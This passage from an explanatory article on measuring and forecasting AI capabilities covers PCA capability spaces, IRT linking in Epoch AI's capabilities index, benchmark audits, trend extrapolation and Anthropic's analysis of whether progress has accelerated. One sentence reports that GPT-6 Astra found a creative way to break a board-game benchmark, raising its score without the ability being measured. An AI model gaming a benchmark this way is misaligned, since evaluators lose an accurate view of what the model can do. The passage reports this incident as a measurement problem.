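The edge doesn't affect forecasts for targets easier than the basis, such as multiplication, because their predicted scores reach 100% first. It does matter for the agent benchmarks, which are harder and are the kind of target people most want to forecast. On AgentBench, the formula gives GPT-4 a score of about 38%, assuming it gets at least 90% on GSM8K. MMLU and HumanEval account for about two-thirds of the gap between that score and the prediction for a perfect model. Leading models have since passed 90% on MMLU, closing part of that gap.

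The same thing happens when Ruan and colleagues convert positions into units of compute, by estimating how much compute a Llama-2 model would have needed to match a given model on a target task. When the task is unscrambling words, perfect scores on all eight basis benchmarks correspond to about 2 × 10²⁵ operations, a little over 20 times what Llama-2-70B used. If a model with those scores improved further, its estimated compute would not change.

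Refitting the curve with newer models can raise the 60% limit in the example. If some of them score 80% on the target, the fitted slope will be steeper. But refitting can't separate two models that both have perfect basis scores, because their positions are identical. If one scores 70% on the target and the other 95%, the formula will still predict the same score for both.

The limit applies only to benchmarks with a maximum score. A rating based on wins and losses against other models can keep rising as long as stronger opponents appear. Ruan and colleagues collected such ratings from Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two models' answers, but did not use them for their predictions.

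### Taking logits first

An obvious fix is to convert the basis scores to logits before running PCA. The method already models the target benchmark with an S-curve, and this change would do the same for the basis benchmarks. In the example, the scores of 95% and 90% become 2.94 and 2.20, and the strong model's position becomes 3.67. If both scores rise to 99%, the position rises to 6.43, and it grows without limit as the scores approach 100%.

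The logit transform amplifies noise near a benchmark's ceiling, for the same reason that the standard error of capability grows there. On a 200-question benchmark, two lucky answers that raise a score from 197 to 199 add 1.1 to the logit, as much as going from 100 right answers to 150. PCA makes this worse because it finds the directions with the largest spread, whether that spread comes from ability or luck. A nearly saturated benchmark could therefore get a large weight because its logits are noisy.

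A perfect score has an infinite logit, so the analyst must also choose a highest value to allow. This cap gives the space an edge again, and the edge's position depends on the value chosen. Treating 100% as 99.5% gives a logit of 5.3 and puts the edge at 7.4 in the example. Treating it as 99.9% gives a logit of 6.9 and puts the edge at 9.7.

Logits do help when models are not all near the ceiling. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, compared ways of predicting missing benchmark scores for 84 recent models. With their preferred method, switching from raw scores to logits reduced the median percentage error from 8.25% to 7.77%. This small gain comes mostly from predicting scores for models that resemble others in the table, so it doesn't show that logits can recover differences that a saturated benchmark didn't measure.

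### What it takes to refresh the basis

A better fix is to add harder benchmarks, but PCA needs a score for every model on every benchmark. Ruan and colleagues had a nearly complete table of scores, with less than 1% missing. They filled each gap with the benchmark's average, ran PCA, replaced the filled-in value with the one that the first component implied, and repeated the last two steps until the values stopped changing.

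This does not work when whole blocks of scores are missing. Suppose the old models have taken only the old benchmarks and the new models only the new ones. The two groups then share no benchmark, so the scores don't show how much stronger the new models are, and filling the gaps with averages would make the groups look about equally capable. Replacing four of the eight benchmarks for all 77 models would take 308 new evaluations, and closed models that their developers have withdrawn can no longer be evaluated.

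The table would need both new benchmarks and many models strong enough to do well on them. If almost all of the 77 models score near zero on a hard benchmark, its scores have little variance, and PCA on unscaled scores will give it little weight. Refitting with the new data also changes the directions and the zero point, so a position of 1.30 in the old space means something different in the new one. A continuous trend therefore requires recomputing the position of every old model.

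The Open LLM Leaderboard was the main source for six of the eight benchmarks in the basis, but its second version replaced all six with harder ones. That version closed in March 2025, so Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, had to run about 2,400 more open models through its six tests themselves to continue the series. They found that newer models exceeded the scores earlier models had reached with the same compute on hard mathematics problems, while scores at a given level of compute stayed fairly stable on four of the other five benchmarks. Forecasting capability from compute therefore requires new constants for new models, even if the benchmarks in the basis are not yet saturated.

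Fitting a new target takes far fewer evaluations than rebuilding the capability space. Ruan and colleagues found that 12 well-chosen models predicted the effect of written-out reasoning on GSM8K about as well as the full set of 47. But they chose the 12 to represent the existing space, so using fewer models depends on already having a good space. Ho and colleagues built a much longer history of capability scores by linking, which doesn't require a dense table of benchmark results.

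### Predicting from a sparse table

Public scores for recent models are much less complete. Zeng and Papailiopoulos collected results for 84 models on 133 benchmarks and found scores for only 23.3% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. An August 2026 update covered 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with scores for 15.0% of the pairs.

The data still had a simple structure. On subsets of benchmarks that the same models had all taken, the first component explained 78 to 90% of the variance, and two components explained more than 91%. Ruan and colleagues had found a similar structure in much weaker models. To fill in the rest of the table, Zeng and Papailiopoulos built BenchPress, which converts percentages to logits and estimates each missing score from the average levels of the model and the benchmark, plus a correction that uses two fitted numbers for each model and two for each benchmark.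 It can use whatever scores a model has, so it doesn't require a fixed set of benchmarks.

In a test that hid half of each model's known scores and predicted them from the rest, BenchPress had a median error of 4.63 percentage points, compared with about 10 for guessing each benchmark's average. On the same data, the method of Ruan and colleagues had a median error of 5.94 points when it used the eight best-covered benchmarks as the basis, with their remaining gaps filled in. The error rose to 12.17, worse than guessing the average, when the whole table was filled in first and all 133 benchmarks were used as the basis. This is strong evidence that the older method needs a table with few missing scores, since the harm from filling in three-quarters of the scores outweighed the benefit of using every benchmark.

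It is weaker evidence about extrapolation, because the hidden scores belonged to models whose other scores were visible, and the table usually also contained similar models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos acknowledge that the older method is better suited to predicting a stronger model's scores from those of weaker models when the table has no comparably strong model.

A test on 27 newly released models came closer to that situation. For each one, BenchPress used only models released earlier, plus a few of the new model's own scores. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Part of this improvement is automatic, because the calculation counts each known score as a prediction with zero error. If a model has 25 scores and ten are known, 40% of the errors are zero regardless of how well BenchPress predicts the rest.

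In another test, Zeng and Papailiopoulos predicted scores for the newest third of the 84 models, using three known scores for each. The errors were smaller when the method had learned from the middle third than from the oldest. They also found that benchmarks are easier to predict when models' scores vary less, as they do near a ceiling.

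## 2025: joining benchmarks of different difficulty on one scale

A sparse table of scores can also show how hard the benchmarks are. In 2025, Ho and colleagues, a team from Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, used such a table to place models and benchmarks on a single scale. On this scale, a weak model from 2023 can be compared with a strong one from 2025 even if they were never tested on the same benchmark. Epoch AI runs a public version of the scale, the ECI, and updates it as new scores arrive.

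### Linking in education and in AI

Examination boards faced the same problem decades earlier. A board that writes a new exam every year can't make it exactly as hard as the last one, so a rise in the average mark from 60% to 65% might mean better pupils or easier questions. A common solution is to repeat some of the old questions in the new exam. If this year's pupils do no better than last year's on the repeated questions, the new questions were probably easier. Testers call this procedure equating and the repeated questions anchors. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) applies equating to AI benchmarks and cites Frederic Lord's 1980 book on IRT as one source of the method.

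AI benchmarks seldom share questions, but researchers can link them through models that have taken more than one. In some ways this is easier than linking school exams through pupils, who would get tired if they sat dozens of exams and would learn from the early ones. A language model normally starts each test afresh, so testers can run it on as many benchmarks as they can afford, at least until its developer withdraws it.

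IRT normally uses the answer to every question, but for many benchmarks only the average scores are public. Ho and colleagues therefore fitted the averages, which let them cover more benchmarks and a wider range of difficulty than earlier uses of IRT on language models. The drawback is that the number of questions in a benchmark no longer affects its weight. MMLU's average over roughly 16,000 questions counts as much as the average of a much smaller test, and splitting a benchmark into two equally hard halves would double its weight.

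### Fitting the curves

Ho and colleagues applied the S-curve to whole benchmarks, so every model has one unknown, its capability C, and every benchmark has two, its difficulty D and its slope a. They had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, or 19% of the possible model-benchmark pairs. That is about seven scores per model and five for each of the 255 unknowns. The benchmarks range from LAMBADA, a word-prediction test from 2016, to tests of AI agents from 2025. Epoch AI ran some of them, including FrontierMath and GPQA Diamond. The other scores came from outside sources, which often tested different models with different prompts and tools.

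The fitting procedure starts with every capability and difficulty at 0 and every slope at 1. It then adjusts all of them together to minimise the sum of the squared gaps between predicted and actual scores. Ho and colleagues added L2 regularisation, a penalty that grows with the square of each unknown, which discourages extreme values that the data hardly support.

Least squares is most sensitive to errors in capability where a benchmark's curve is steep. On a curve with a slope of 1, if a model scores 40% and the fit predicts 50%, the error is 0.4 units of capability and adds 0.01 to the sum of squares. If the model scores 1% and the fit predicts 0.1%, the error is 2.3 units but adds less than 0.0001. When every model scores near the floor or the ceiling, placing the benchmark accurately therefore barely reduces the sum of squares, so the penalty has the most influence on those benchmarks.

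The scores don't determine the scale's zero or unit, since shifting or stretching the scale changes no prediction as long as the slopes shrink to match the stretch. Ho and colleagues fixed both by giving WinoGrande a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. This makes fits to different data comparable, but doesn't improve any of them.

Two groups of benchmarks can be put on one scale only if they have enough models in common. If they share none, each group has its own arbitrary zero and unit. One shared model aligns the two scales at a single point, but the second scale can still stretch or shrink around that point. Fixing the stretch as well takes at least two shared models with different capabilities, and in practice many more, because single scores are noisy. Ho and colleagues therefore kept only models with scores on at least four benchmarks. The results were very similar when they varied this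 minimum.

On this scale, GPT-4 (March 2023) has a capability of 1.60, Claude 3.5 Sonnet (June 2024) 1.81, OpenAI's o3 2.51 and GPT-5 2.65. The curves fit most of the data fairly well, with an average R² of 0.71 for benchmarks with more than 25 scores and 0.81 for those with more than 40. But the curves were fitted to these same scores, so the R² values show that one number per model summarises the scores well, not how well it would predict new ones.

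### A chain of three benchmarks

A small example shows how the links work and where they are weak. Suppose there are three benchmarks of 200 questions each, all with a slope of 1, and the first has a difficulty of 0 by definition. Each result then fixes the next unknown:

| Result | Calculation | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| Model X scores 88% on benchmark 1 | X has a capability of 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.22 |
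| Model X scores 27% on benchmark 2 | Benchmark 2 has a difficulty of 2 + 1 = 3 | 0.27 |
| Model Y scores 73% on benchmark 2 | Y has a capability of 3 + 1 = 4 | 0.31 |
| Model Y scores 2% on benchmark 3 | Benchmark 3 has a difficulty of 4 + 3.9 = 7.9 | 0.59 |

Model Y was never tested on benchmark 1, but the chain still places it four units above that benchmark's difficulty. Its expected score there is about 98%, too close to the maximum to measure its ability well. Each step in the chain adds sampling error. The gap between X and Y has a standard error of 0.22, compared with 0.31 for Y's distance from the start of the chain, because both models were tested on benchmark 2.

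The last step is by far the weakest, because a score of 2% means only four right answers out of 200. Two fewer right answers (1%) would raise benchmark 3's estimated difficulty by 0.7, to 8.6, while two more (3%) would lower it by only 0.4, to 7.5. Random errors therefore tend to make a hard benchmark look harder than it is.

The slope matters even more. The same 2% score puts benchmark 3's difficulty at 5.9 if its slope is 2, and at 11.8 if its slope is 0.5. One score can't determine both slope and difficulty, and a second model that also scores about 2% would hardly help.

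Scores from a more capable model would greatly improve the estimate. Suppose model Z scores 95% on benchmark 2 and 40% on benchmark 3. The first score puts Z's capability at 5.9. The second, together with Y's 2%, implies that benchmark 3 has a slope of about 1.8 and a difficulty of about 6.2. The first estimate of 7.9 was therefore too high by 1.7 units, nearly as much as the gap between X and Y. Even the new estimate depends on a score near the ceiling of benchmark 2, where the standard error for Z's capability alone is 0.32. Dozens of models with similar scores would reduce this random error, but they wouldn't correct an error that affects them all, such as one caused by faulty questions in benchmark 2.

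This is why Ho and colleagues suspect that their fit overestimates the difficulty of the newest benchmarks. The strongest models of 2025 were therefore probably not as far below the hardest tests as they seemed.

Slopes also affect the distances between models. If benchmark 2 had a slope of 2 instead of 1, its difficulty would be 2.5 and model Y would have a capability of 3. Y would still rank above X, but the gap between them would be one unit instead of two. So a scale can rank every model correctly and still show the wrong amount of progress between them.

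### Keeping the index going

At its launch, the ECI combined nearly 40 benchmarks. It now uses 59 and reports scores for 264 models, according to Epoch AI. It still includes old tests such as HellaSwag and GSM8K because they help place weaker models on the scale. The index leaves out models from before 2023 because they have too few scores.

New benchmarks must be added steadily to keep the top of the scale measurable. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) for 8 July announced 13 benchmarks for its wider collection, seven of which feed into the ECI, after announcing nine in June. Two of Epoch AI's own tests from that summer are also in the ECI. MirrorCode asks models to rebuild real programs from scratch, some of them tens of thousands of lines long, and the best model at the time scored 56%. EBR-bench tests whether models learn from experience by having them play a complex board game repeatedly.

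A new benchmark still needs attention after it enters the index. By October, GPT-6 Astra had found what Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, called a creative way to break the board-game test. Such a trick can raise a model's score without raising the ability that the benchmark is meant to measure, and the fit cannot distinguish this from a real improvement in that ability.

The ECI's method has also changed. Ho and colleagues estimated uncertainty by moving one model's capability until the fit became 5% worse, which measures how sensitive the fit is but gives no probability. *Updating the ECI methodology to use a Bayesian model* (Barry, 2026) replaces least squares with a Bayesian fit, whose uncertainty estimates are better justified. The new fit produces thousands of sets of plausible values for all the unknowns. A model's ECI is the average of its values across these sets, and the published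 interval covers the middle 90% of them.

During this fit, Epoch AI sets the scale's zero and unit by requiring the difficulties to sum to zero and the slopes to have a geometric mean of one. It also assumes that slopes cluster around a common value and estimates their spread from the data. This assumption matters little for a benchmark with many scores in the middle range, but it largely determines the slope, and therefore the difficulty, of a new benchmark on which every model scores near zero.

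After the fit, Epoch AI rescales each set of values so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Neither model's score therefore has any uncertainty of its own. Uncertainty about the distance between them instead affects every other model's score, because that distance sets the size of a point. For example, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 in November 2026. That is 24 points above GPT-5, or 1.2 times the distance between the two reference models. If the true distance between the reference models were 10% larger than estimated, with everything else the same, Fable 5.2 would score 172. The effect is larger for models further above GPT-5.

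Since all the unknowns are fitted together, a new score for one model can change other models' values. Epoch AI warns that a model's ECI may shift slightly even if its own data haven't changed, and that it may revise the reference points. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gave GPT-6 Astra 166 and Claude Fable 5.1 164. By 23 October 2026, they stood at 169 and 166, according to *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026). Extra scores for the two models or changes elsewhere in the fit could explain the difference. Fable 5.2's 174 is eight points above Astra's earlier value, but only five above the October one. A trend line should therefore use values from a single fit rather than numbers collected from announcements.

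The ECI's treatment of repeated tests has a smaller side effect, which is to favor models that have been tested more often. When a model has several scores on a benchmark, for instance at different levels of thinking effort, Epoch AI takes the highest, because the index is meant to capture the upper end of what the model can do. But the highest of several noisy scores is usually a little too high, and the error tends to grow with the number of runs. If a model's true accuracy is 50% on a 200-question test, the best of five equivalent runs will average about 54%, which adds 0.16 units to its estimated capability at a slope of 1.

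Separate indices are also harder to compare when they have little overlap. Anthropic's internal version of the ECI covers about 300 models, mostly from Epoch AI's public data, and hundreds of benchmarks, mostly its own. Few models have scores on both the internal and public benchmarks, so the index's scores are not directly comparable with Epoch AI's, according to *Epoch AI*, a page of third-party notes. Both versions use the same kind of statistical model, but their scales can still have different zeros and units.

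### Auditing the benchmarks

Faults in a benchmark carry over to any scale that includes it, and those in a hard benchmark do the most damage because few other benchmarks measure the strongest models. FrontierMath shows how large such faults can be. Epoch AI's *Less than 70 percent of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* reported known, uncorrected errors in 2% of the problems and used 10% as a cautious estimate of the error rate. On 11 May 2026, Epoch AI announced on its *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* page that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems.

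Human reviewers found even more errors. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)* records that the new version of 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, leaving 338. The error rate was about four times the cautious estimate, even though expert mathematicians had written and checked the problems. Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* reports that the corrections raised scores but left the rankings broadly similar.

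Errors in a benchmark can shift the scale even when rankings stay similar. The ECI now counts a raw score of 40% on the old version of the easier tiers as 70%. Under the cautious estimate of 10% errors, the same score would have counted as only 44%. At a slope of 1, using 70% instead of 44% lowers the benchmark's estimated difficulty by 1.1 units relative to the model's ability. If the benchmark's difficulty is already fixed, the model's estimated ability rises by 1.1 units instead. A joint fit splits the change between the two, which also affects the estimates for other models and benchmarks linked to them.

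When a model has been tested on both versions, Epoch AI uses only the new score, which reduces the need for such corrections. Models tested only on the old version still need the correction, which assumes that every faulty problem counted as a failure. The audit also did not address doubts about using the index to compare OpenAI's models with others, which arise because OpenAI paid for the development of FrontierMath and has exclusive access to some of the problems.

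In October 2026, Epoch AI extended its audits to other benchmarks under the name Benchmark Reviews. That month, Mantell and Stewart reported that one benchmark was "Verified", three were "Flawed", and four had too little public information for a verdict. Eight benchmarks are too few to estimate how common flaws are, especially if reviewers start with tests they already suspect. But half couldn't be judged, so an index that relied only on verified benchmarks would probably lose many of its links.

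### Fixed anchors between eras

Zhu's *The Price of Intelligence*, first released in August 2026 and revised in November, links benchmarks in two stages instead of one joint fit. The paper estimates how fast AI has become cheaper after accounting for its rising quality, which requires a capability scale that stays consistent over time. Zhu fitted this scale to 4,605 scores for 782 models on 64 benchmarks.

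The first stage fits only ten anchor benchmarks, with GPQA Diamond set at difficulty 0 and slope 1. The second stage holds the anchors' difficulties and slopes fixed and estimates everything else relative to them. Zhu chose the anchors by a rule set in advance. Each benchmark needed at least ten scores from models released before July 2024 and ten from later models, so that it linked the older and newer models. The later models' scores also needed a standard deviation of at least 10 percentage points, which excluded saturated tests.

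Fixing the anchors stops a new benchmark with few scores from distorting the scale that joins the eras. It also makes the link between eras explicit enough to test. However, any defect in an anchor carries over to the rest of the scale. For example, if newer models have seen the answers to an old anchor in their training data, their scores on it will be inflated and the fit will overestimate their ability. The sources of the scores are also some reason for concern, because developers themselves reported 40% of the anchor scores, against 19% of the others.

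Zhu's audit looked for differential functioning, where a test is easier for one group than for another of the same ability. The planned main test compared models released before and after each benchmark's publication. It couldn't work for seven of the ten anchors, because those benchmarks were older than nearly every model in the data. A second test compared models by release year, adjusting for how scores flatten near the ceiling, and flagged six of the nine anchors it covered. Leaked answers could explain this pattern, but so could other changes between model generations, such as a shift in what developers train models to do.

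When Zhu removed the six flagged anchors and fitted the scale again, the ranking of 496 models hardly changed, with a rank correlation of 0.998. The distances between them changed enough to alter the paper's main result. Zhu estimated the fall in price with a regression of this form:

log(price) = constant + β × capability + an effect for each month

The monthly effects show how the price of a given level of capability changes. With all ten anchors and the capability estimates taken as exact, this price fell by 59% a year. Without the six, it fell by 32%. Average capability rose by about 1.5 standard deviations in both cases, but β, the extra price per standard deviation of capability, dropped from 1.00 to 0.48 without the six, so the same gain in capability accounted for a much smaller fall in price.

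This result is sensitive to how measurement error is treated. When Zhu replaced the exact estimates with random draws that reflected their uncertainty, the annual fall changed from 40% to 29%, and the interval for the change included zero. Zhu had planned to use those draws as the main method, but they also weaken the estimated relation between capability and price, so they may hide a real effect. The audit doesn't settle which scale is right, since the list of suspect anchors came from the audit itself. But it does show that a rank correlation of 0.998 is no evidence that the distances are sound, and both capability trends and the price index depend on those distances.

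The estimates were most precise for the strongest models, although Zhu had also expected saturation to make those estimates the least precise. The typical standard error fell from 0.187 in the weakest fifth of models to 0.084 in the strongest fifth. Strong models have an advantage here because testers run them on more benchmarks.

However, the fit could hardly have detected a ceiling effect. It converts every score to a logit and assumes the same noise, 0.449, everywhere on the curve, so a score of 99% is treated as measuring capability as precisely as 50% on the same benchmark. Yet sampling alone gives the logit of a 200-question score a standard error of 0.14 at 50% and 0.71 at 99%. The small errors for frontier models therefore show that these models have many scores, but they aren't evidence that those scores are still informative.

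### Is the index "saturation-proof"?

Epoch AI's *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* describes the index as "saturation-proof" because linking benchmarks lets comparisons continue after individual ones saturate. This is right for individual benchmarks. When one saturates, the trend line can continue on a harder benchmark whose difficulty is known relative to the first. Old scores remain useful for placing older models on the scale. When a strong model scores 99% on an easy test, that score adds little information to the fit, which relies on harder tests instead. A capability space built with PCA on raw scores would still give the easy test its full weight.

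Linking can't replace a hard test that doesn't exist, though. Take two strong models with capabilities of 8 and 10, and give them the first two benchmarks from the earlier chain, followed by a third with a difficulty of 8. Each has 200 questions and a slope of 1:

| Benchmark | Expected wrong answers at capability 8 | Expected wrong answers at capability 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark 1, difficulty 0 | 0.07 | 0.01 |
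| Benchmark 2, difficulty 3 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| Benchmark 3, difficulty 8 | 100 | 24 |

On the first two benchmarks together, the models differ by about one wrong answer in 400. The second model is as far ahead of the first as Y was ahead of X, but no statistical method can reliably detect that gap from a one-answer difference. On the third benchmark, they differ by 76 answers.

Adding more easy tests is a poor substitute for adding harder ones. Ten more benchmarks like the second would raise the expected difference to about 13 wrong answers, which would be enough if every answer key were correct. But if 1% of the questions had wrong keys and nobody knew, the estimated gap would shrink from 2 units to about 0.4, because near the ceiling those errors would account for most of the answers marked wrong.

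A hard test must also overlap with the easier ones in the range of ability it measures. Epoch AI's SpireClimb benchmark, in which models play the card-based video game Slay the Spire, shows how quickly that overlap can shrink. Within six months, the best models went from struggling to win at all to winning over 90% of games at the basic difficulty. Mantell and Stewart report that GPT-6 Astra won 98% of games at that difficulty but 17% at the hardest setting, where GPT-6.1 Sol won 20% and the other models won almost none.

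If both settings had a slope of 1, Astra's results would put them 5.5 units apart. If Astra had won 97% or 99% at the basic setting, the distance would be 5.1 or 6.2. So even with the same model playing the same game, a change of one percentage point shifts the estimated distance by 0.4 to 0.7 units. Adding intermediate difficulty settings would make the estimate more reliable, since each model could then take some tests that it sometimes wins and sometimes loses.

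Harder tests are also becoming more difficult to make. Reasoning benchmarks have usually consisted of text-only tasks that are easy to grade and that human experts can solve within hours. Epoch AI argued in May 2026 that this recipe was obsolete and that new benchmarks would have to give up at least one of these features. Giving up any of them can weaken the links between benchmarks on a shared scale. Longer tasks cost more to run, so a benchmark may have fewer of them and test fewer models, and answers that are hard to grade make scores noisier.

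A model gets an ECI only if it has four scores between 10% and 90%, so one with nearly perfect results on every benchmark gets none. Without this rule, such a model's estimated capability would depend on an arbitrary choice, because the fit enters a perfect score as 99.9% and a different cap would change the estimate. Once frontier models saturated every benchmark, the index would have a gap at the frontier. A gap is easier to interpret than a false plateau, but forecasters would still have no measurement there until someone built a harder test.

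## 2025 to 2026: extending the joined scale into the future

A joined scale makes forecasting simple, because one can plot the best model's capability against its release date and extend the line. Ho and colleagues made such a forecast in 2025, and within about a year the best models had exceeded it. It is harder to establish by how much, because few benchmarks were hard enough to measure those models.

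### A straight line to 2028

Ho and colleagues fitted their trend only to models that were the most capable on their scale at release. These models' capability rose by 0.55 units a year (95% confidence interval 0.45 to 0.67), which is about the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Extending the line gives a capability of about 4.4 by October 2028. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 with a capability of 2.65, and adding 3.2 years of growth at this rate, or about 1.74 units, gives the same figure.

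Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 are 0.84 units apart on the paper's scale and 20 points apart on the public ECI, so one unit equals about 24 points. The trend then converts to about 13 points a year, and the forecast for October 2028 converts to an ECI of about 192. This conversion is approximate because the two fits use different data.

The line doesn't account for what drives progress. Developers have been using both more training compute and better algorithms, and a slowdown in either would make capabilities fall below the line. To estimate the contribution of algorithms, Ho and colleagues first measured how much capability rose with compute alone by comparing models within three Llama families. After subtracting that gain, they found that frontier models still improved by about 0.3 units a year. If compute stopped growing and algorithms kept improving at that rate, the forecast for October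 2028 would be 3.6 instead of 4.4. But the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1 to 0.5, because the three families yielded very different estimates.

### Converting capability into task length

A capability of 4.4 means little to most people, so Ho and colleagues also converted their scale into time horizons. A model's time horizon is the time that humans need for tasks on which the model succeeds half the time. They fitted the conversion to about 60% of the models with known time horizons and checked it on the rest, where it had an R² of 0.85:

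time horizon = exp(3.69 × C − 4.58)

The formula gives the horizon in minutes. For o3, with a capability of 2.51, it gives 108 minutes, while Epoch AI lists a measured horizon of 91 minutes. For GPT-5 it gives 181, which is plausible as minutes (about three hours) but not as hours.

The joined scale predicted time horizons better than most single benchmarks did. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough data, the median R² was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but that figure was based on only about ten models, so Ho and colleagues gave it little weight.

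The paper gives two doubling times for the horizon, about five months in the main text and about four in a footnote. The footnote's figure matches the formula. A gain of 0.55 units a year multiplies the horizon by exp(3.69 × 0.55), or 7.6, which means it doubles every 4.1 months. A five-month doubling time would require a trend of 0.45 units a year, the bottom of the confidence interval.

The forecast horizon for October 2028 is also inconsistent. The paper gives 17 weeks, with an interval of 2.6 to 30 weeks. Putting a capability of 4.4 into the formula gives about 1,900 hours, which is 48 working weeks of 40 hours or 11 weeks around the clock. Rounding does not explain the gap, since an error of 0.05 in the capability changes the horizon by only 20%.

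Larger errors matter much more because the conversion is exponential. Every increase of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, doubles the horizon. This is close to the five points that Epoch AI quoted when it launched the index. Even if the conversion is perfect, the confidence interval for the trend therefore becomes a thirteenfold range of horizons by October 2028.

### Forecasting from September 2024

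Ho and colleagues tested their method by pretending it was September 2024 and extending the line from there. They chose the date to be as unfavourable as possible, just as OpenAI introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Every model that set a new record after the cutoff was a reasoning model. The forecast slightly underestimated the following year's models.

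The error came from a change in the pace of progress, not from the scale, which could still measure the new models. A better-calibrated scale would not have helped, because the earlier scores gave no sign that developers were about to find a new way to improve their models.

The paper therefore also includes a method for detecting changes of pace. It fits two connected straight lines to the frontier, estimates the date of the break from the data, and flags an acceleration if the second slope is at least twice the first. When Ho and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with moderate noise, it detected a doubling of the pace two to three months after the speedup began, if all models sped up. Raising the noise from half the baseline to four times the baseline made detection take about four times as long.

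The detector also raised many false alarms. When the simulated pace did not change, it reported an acceleration 38% of the time on average, and between 14% and 54% depending on the noise and the length of the record. If it never missed a real acceleration, an alarm would raise the probability of one from 50% to 72%, or from 20% to only 40%.

The simulation also assumed that benchmarks would keep getting harder at a steady rate. If new hard benchmarks stop appearing, the noise at the top of the scale grows just when models are pulling ahead, so detection could take much longer than three months.

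On real data, the detector found a break in spring 2024, when the slope rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. The ratio of 1.95 was just below the threshold of two, so the detector technically did not raise an alarm. Epoch AI found nearly the same break on the public index. Across 17 record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025, the slope rose from 8.3 to 15.5 points a year around April 2024. The 90% interval for the ratio was 1.3 to 3.1, and the interval for the break date was March 2023 to August 2024.

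Much of that contrast comes from one year in which the record barely rose. Epoch AI notes that GPT-4 led the index for about a year after March 2023, longer than any model since. In Epoch AI's table, the record rose by 17 points in the 15 months before GPT-4, or about 13 points a year, which is not far below the pace after the break. It then rose by less than one point until Claude 3 Opus arrived in February 2024. But the intervals for these older models are about 15 to 30 points wide, so their scores are weak evidence either way.

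In April 2026, Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* compared eight kinds of trend, from a straight line to a curve that reaches infinity on a finite date, by how well each predicted later models. Separate straight lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models gave the best forecasts for the ECI, time horizons and a mathematics index. The reasoning line started higher and rose two to three times as fast. A single straight line was best for WeirdML, which tests models under restrictive conditions that developers have not targeted in training. On any one measure, several accelerating curves did nearly as well as the separate lines, so the data were not enough to determine how fast progress would be from then on.

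### Claude Mythos Preview

That same month, Anthropic introduced Claude Mythos Preview, which it gave only to selected partners because of the model's hacking abilities. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model places it on the AECI, the company's internal version of the ECI. Anthropic wanted to know whether progress had sped up, because its safety policy sets a threshold at the point where AI doubles the pace of AI progress.

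The card measures acceleration with a slope ratio, the slope of the trend after a chosen break divided by the slope before it. Anthropic included only those of its models that had set a new company record, and placed the break at each of the three models before Mythos Preview in turn. The ratio ranged from 1.86 to 4.3.

Placing the break at Claude Opus 4.6, the most recent of the three, gave the highest ratio. The slope rose from 15.7 to 67.4 points a year, but the second slope depended on one new model, Mythos Preview, released two months after Opus 4.6. At the earlier pace, two months would have added 2.6 points, so an error of one point in Mythos Preview's score would change the ratio by about 0.4. Placing the break further back gives a steadier estimate but mixes Mythos Preview's jump with the gains of earlier models.

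To estimate the uncertainty of its scores, Anthropic refitted the scale 100 times, each time on a random 80% of the benchmarks, and reported the middle 95% of the results. The error bars for Mythos Preview were quite large, but they may still be too small, because any two of these subsets share most of their benchmarks. For a simple average, the range of results from 80% subsets is only about half as wide as an ordinary confidence interval. This method also can't detect whether all the benchmarks are too easy, because every subset would have the same problem.

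Anthropic also ran a walk-forward check, refitting the whole scale at each past release date with only the data available then. This tested whether every new model looks like a break in the trend when it first appears, which could happen if, for example, developers test a new model first on tasks that suit it. When Anthropic removed groups of benchmarks and models in other checks, the trend still bent upward, but the size of the bend varied considerably.

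Anthropic acknowledges in the card that most of the benchmarks were too easy for Mythos Preview and that few were hard enough to measure its ability precisely. Similarly, Anthropic's automated tests of AI research skills no longer gave evidence that the model lacked worrying abilities. Anthropic stopped reporting the tests with a maximum score because they did not distinguish between recent models.

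This shortage could bias the slope in either direction. Faulty questions limit how high a model can score, which would hide part of a real jump. But choosing benchmarks that favour the model's strengths would exaggerate the jump, and Anthropic considered the choice of benchmarks its greatest source of uncertainty.

### Was AI causing the acceleration?

Anthropic accepted that the trend had bent upward but gave four reasons for not crediting a doubling of the pace to AI:

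- Staff told interviewers that they had made the main advances without much help from the AI models of the time.
- The slope reflects the work that went into building Mythos Preview, so it cannot show how much Mythos Preview itself would speed up later work.
- Technical staff reported that the model made them about four times as productive, but research also needs compute, so overall progress would speed up by less than a factor of two.
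- Early reports of major discoveries by the model turned out to involve smaller contributions than they first seemed.

The first reason is the most direct, but outsiders could not check it because Anthropic kept the details of the advances secret. The third depends on how strongly progress responds to researchers' output. Anthropic estimated that doubling the pace of progress would take roughly a 40-fold productivity gain, about ten times the reported fourfold gain. If the pace grows as a fixed power of output, that estimate implies an exponent of 0.19, and a fourfold gain would multiply the pace by 1.3. With an exponent of 0.4, the same gain would multiply it by 1.7.

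In May, METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, objected to similar reasoning in Anthropic's February risk report. It found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions. METR also thought the argument overlooked the possibility of a large acceleration before AI could fully automate research.

### From one jump to a steeper trend

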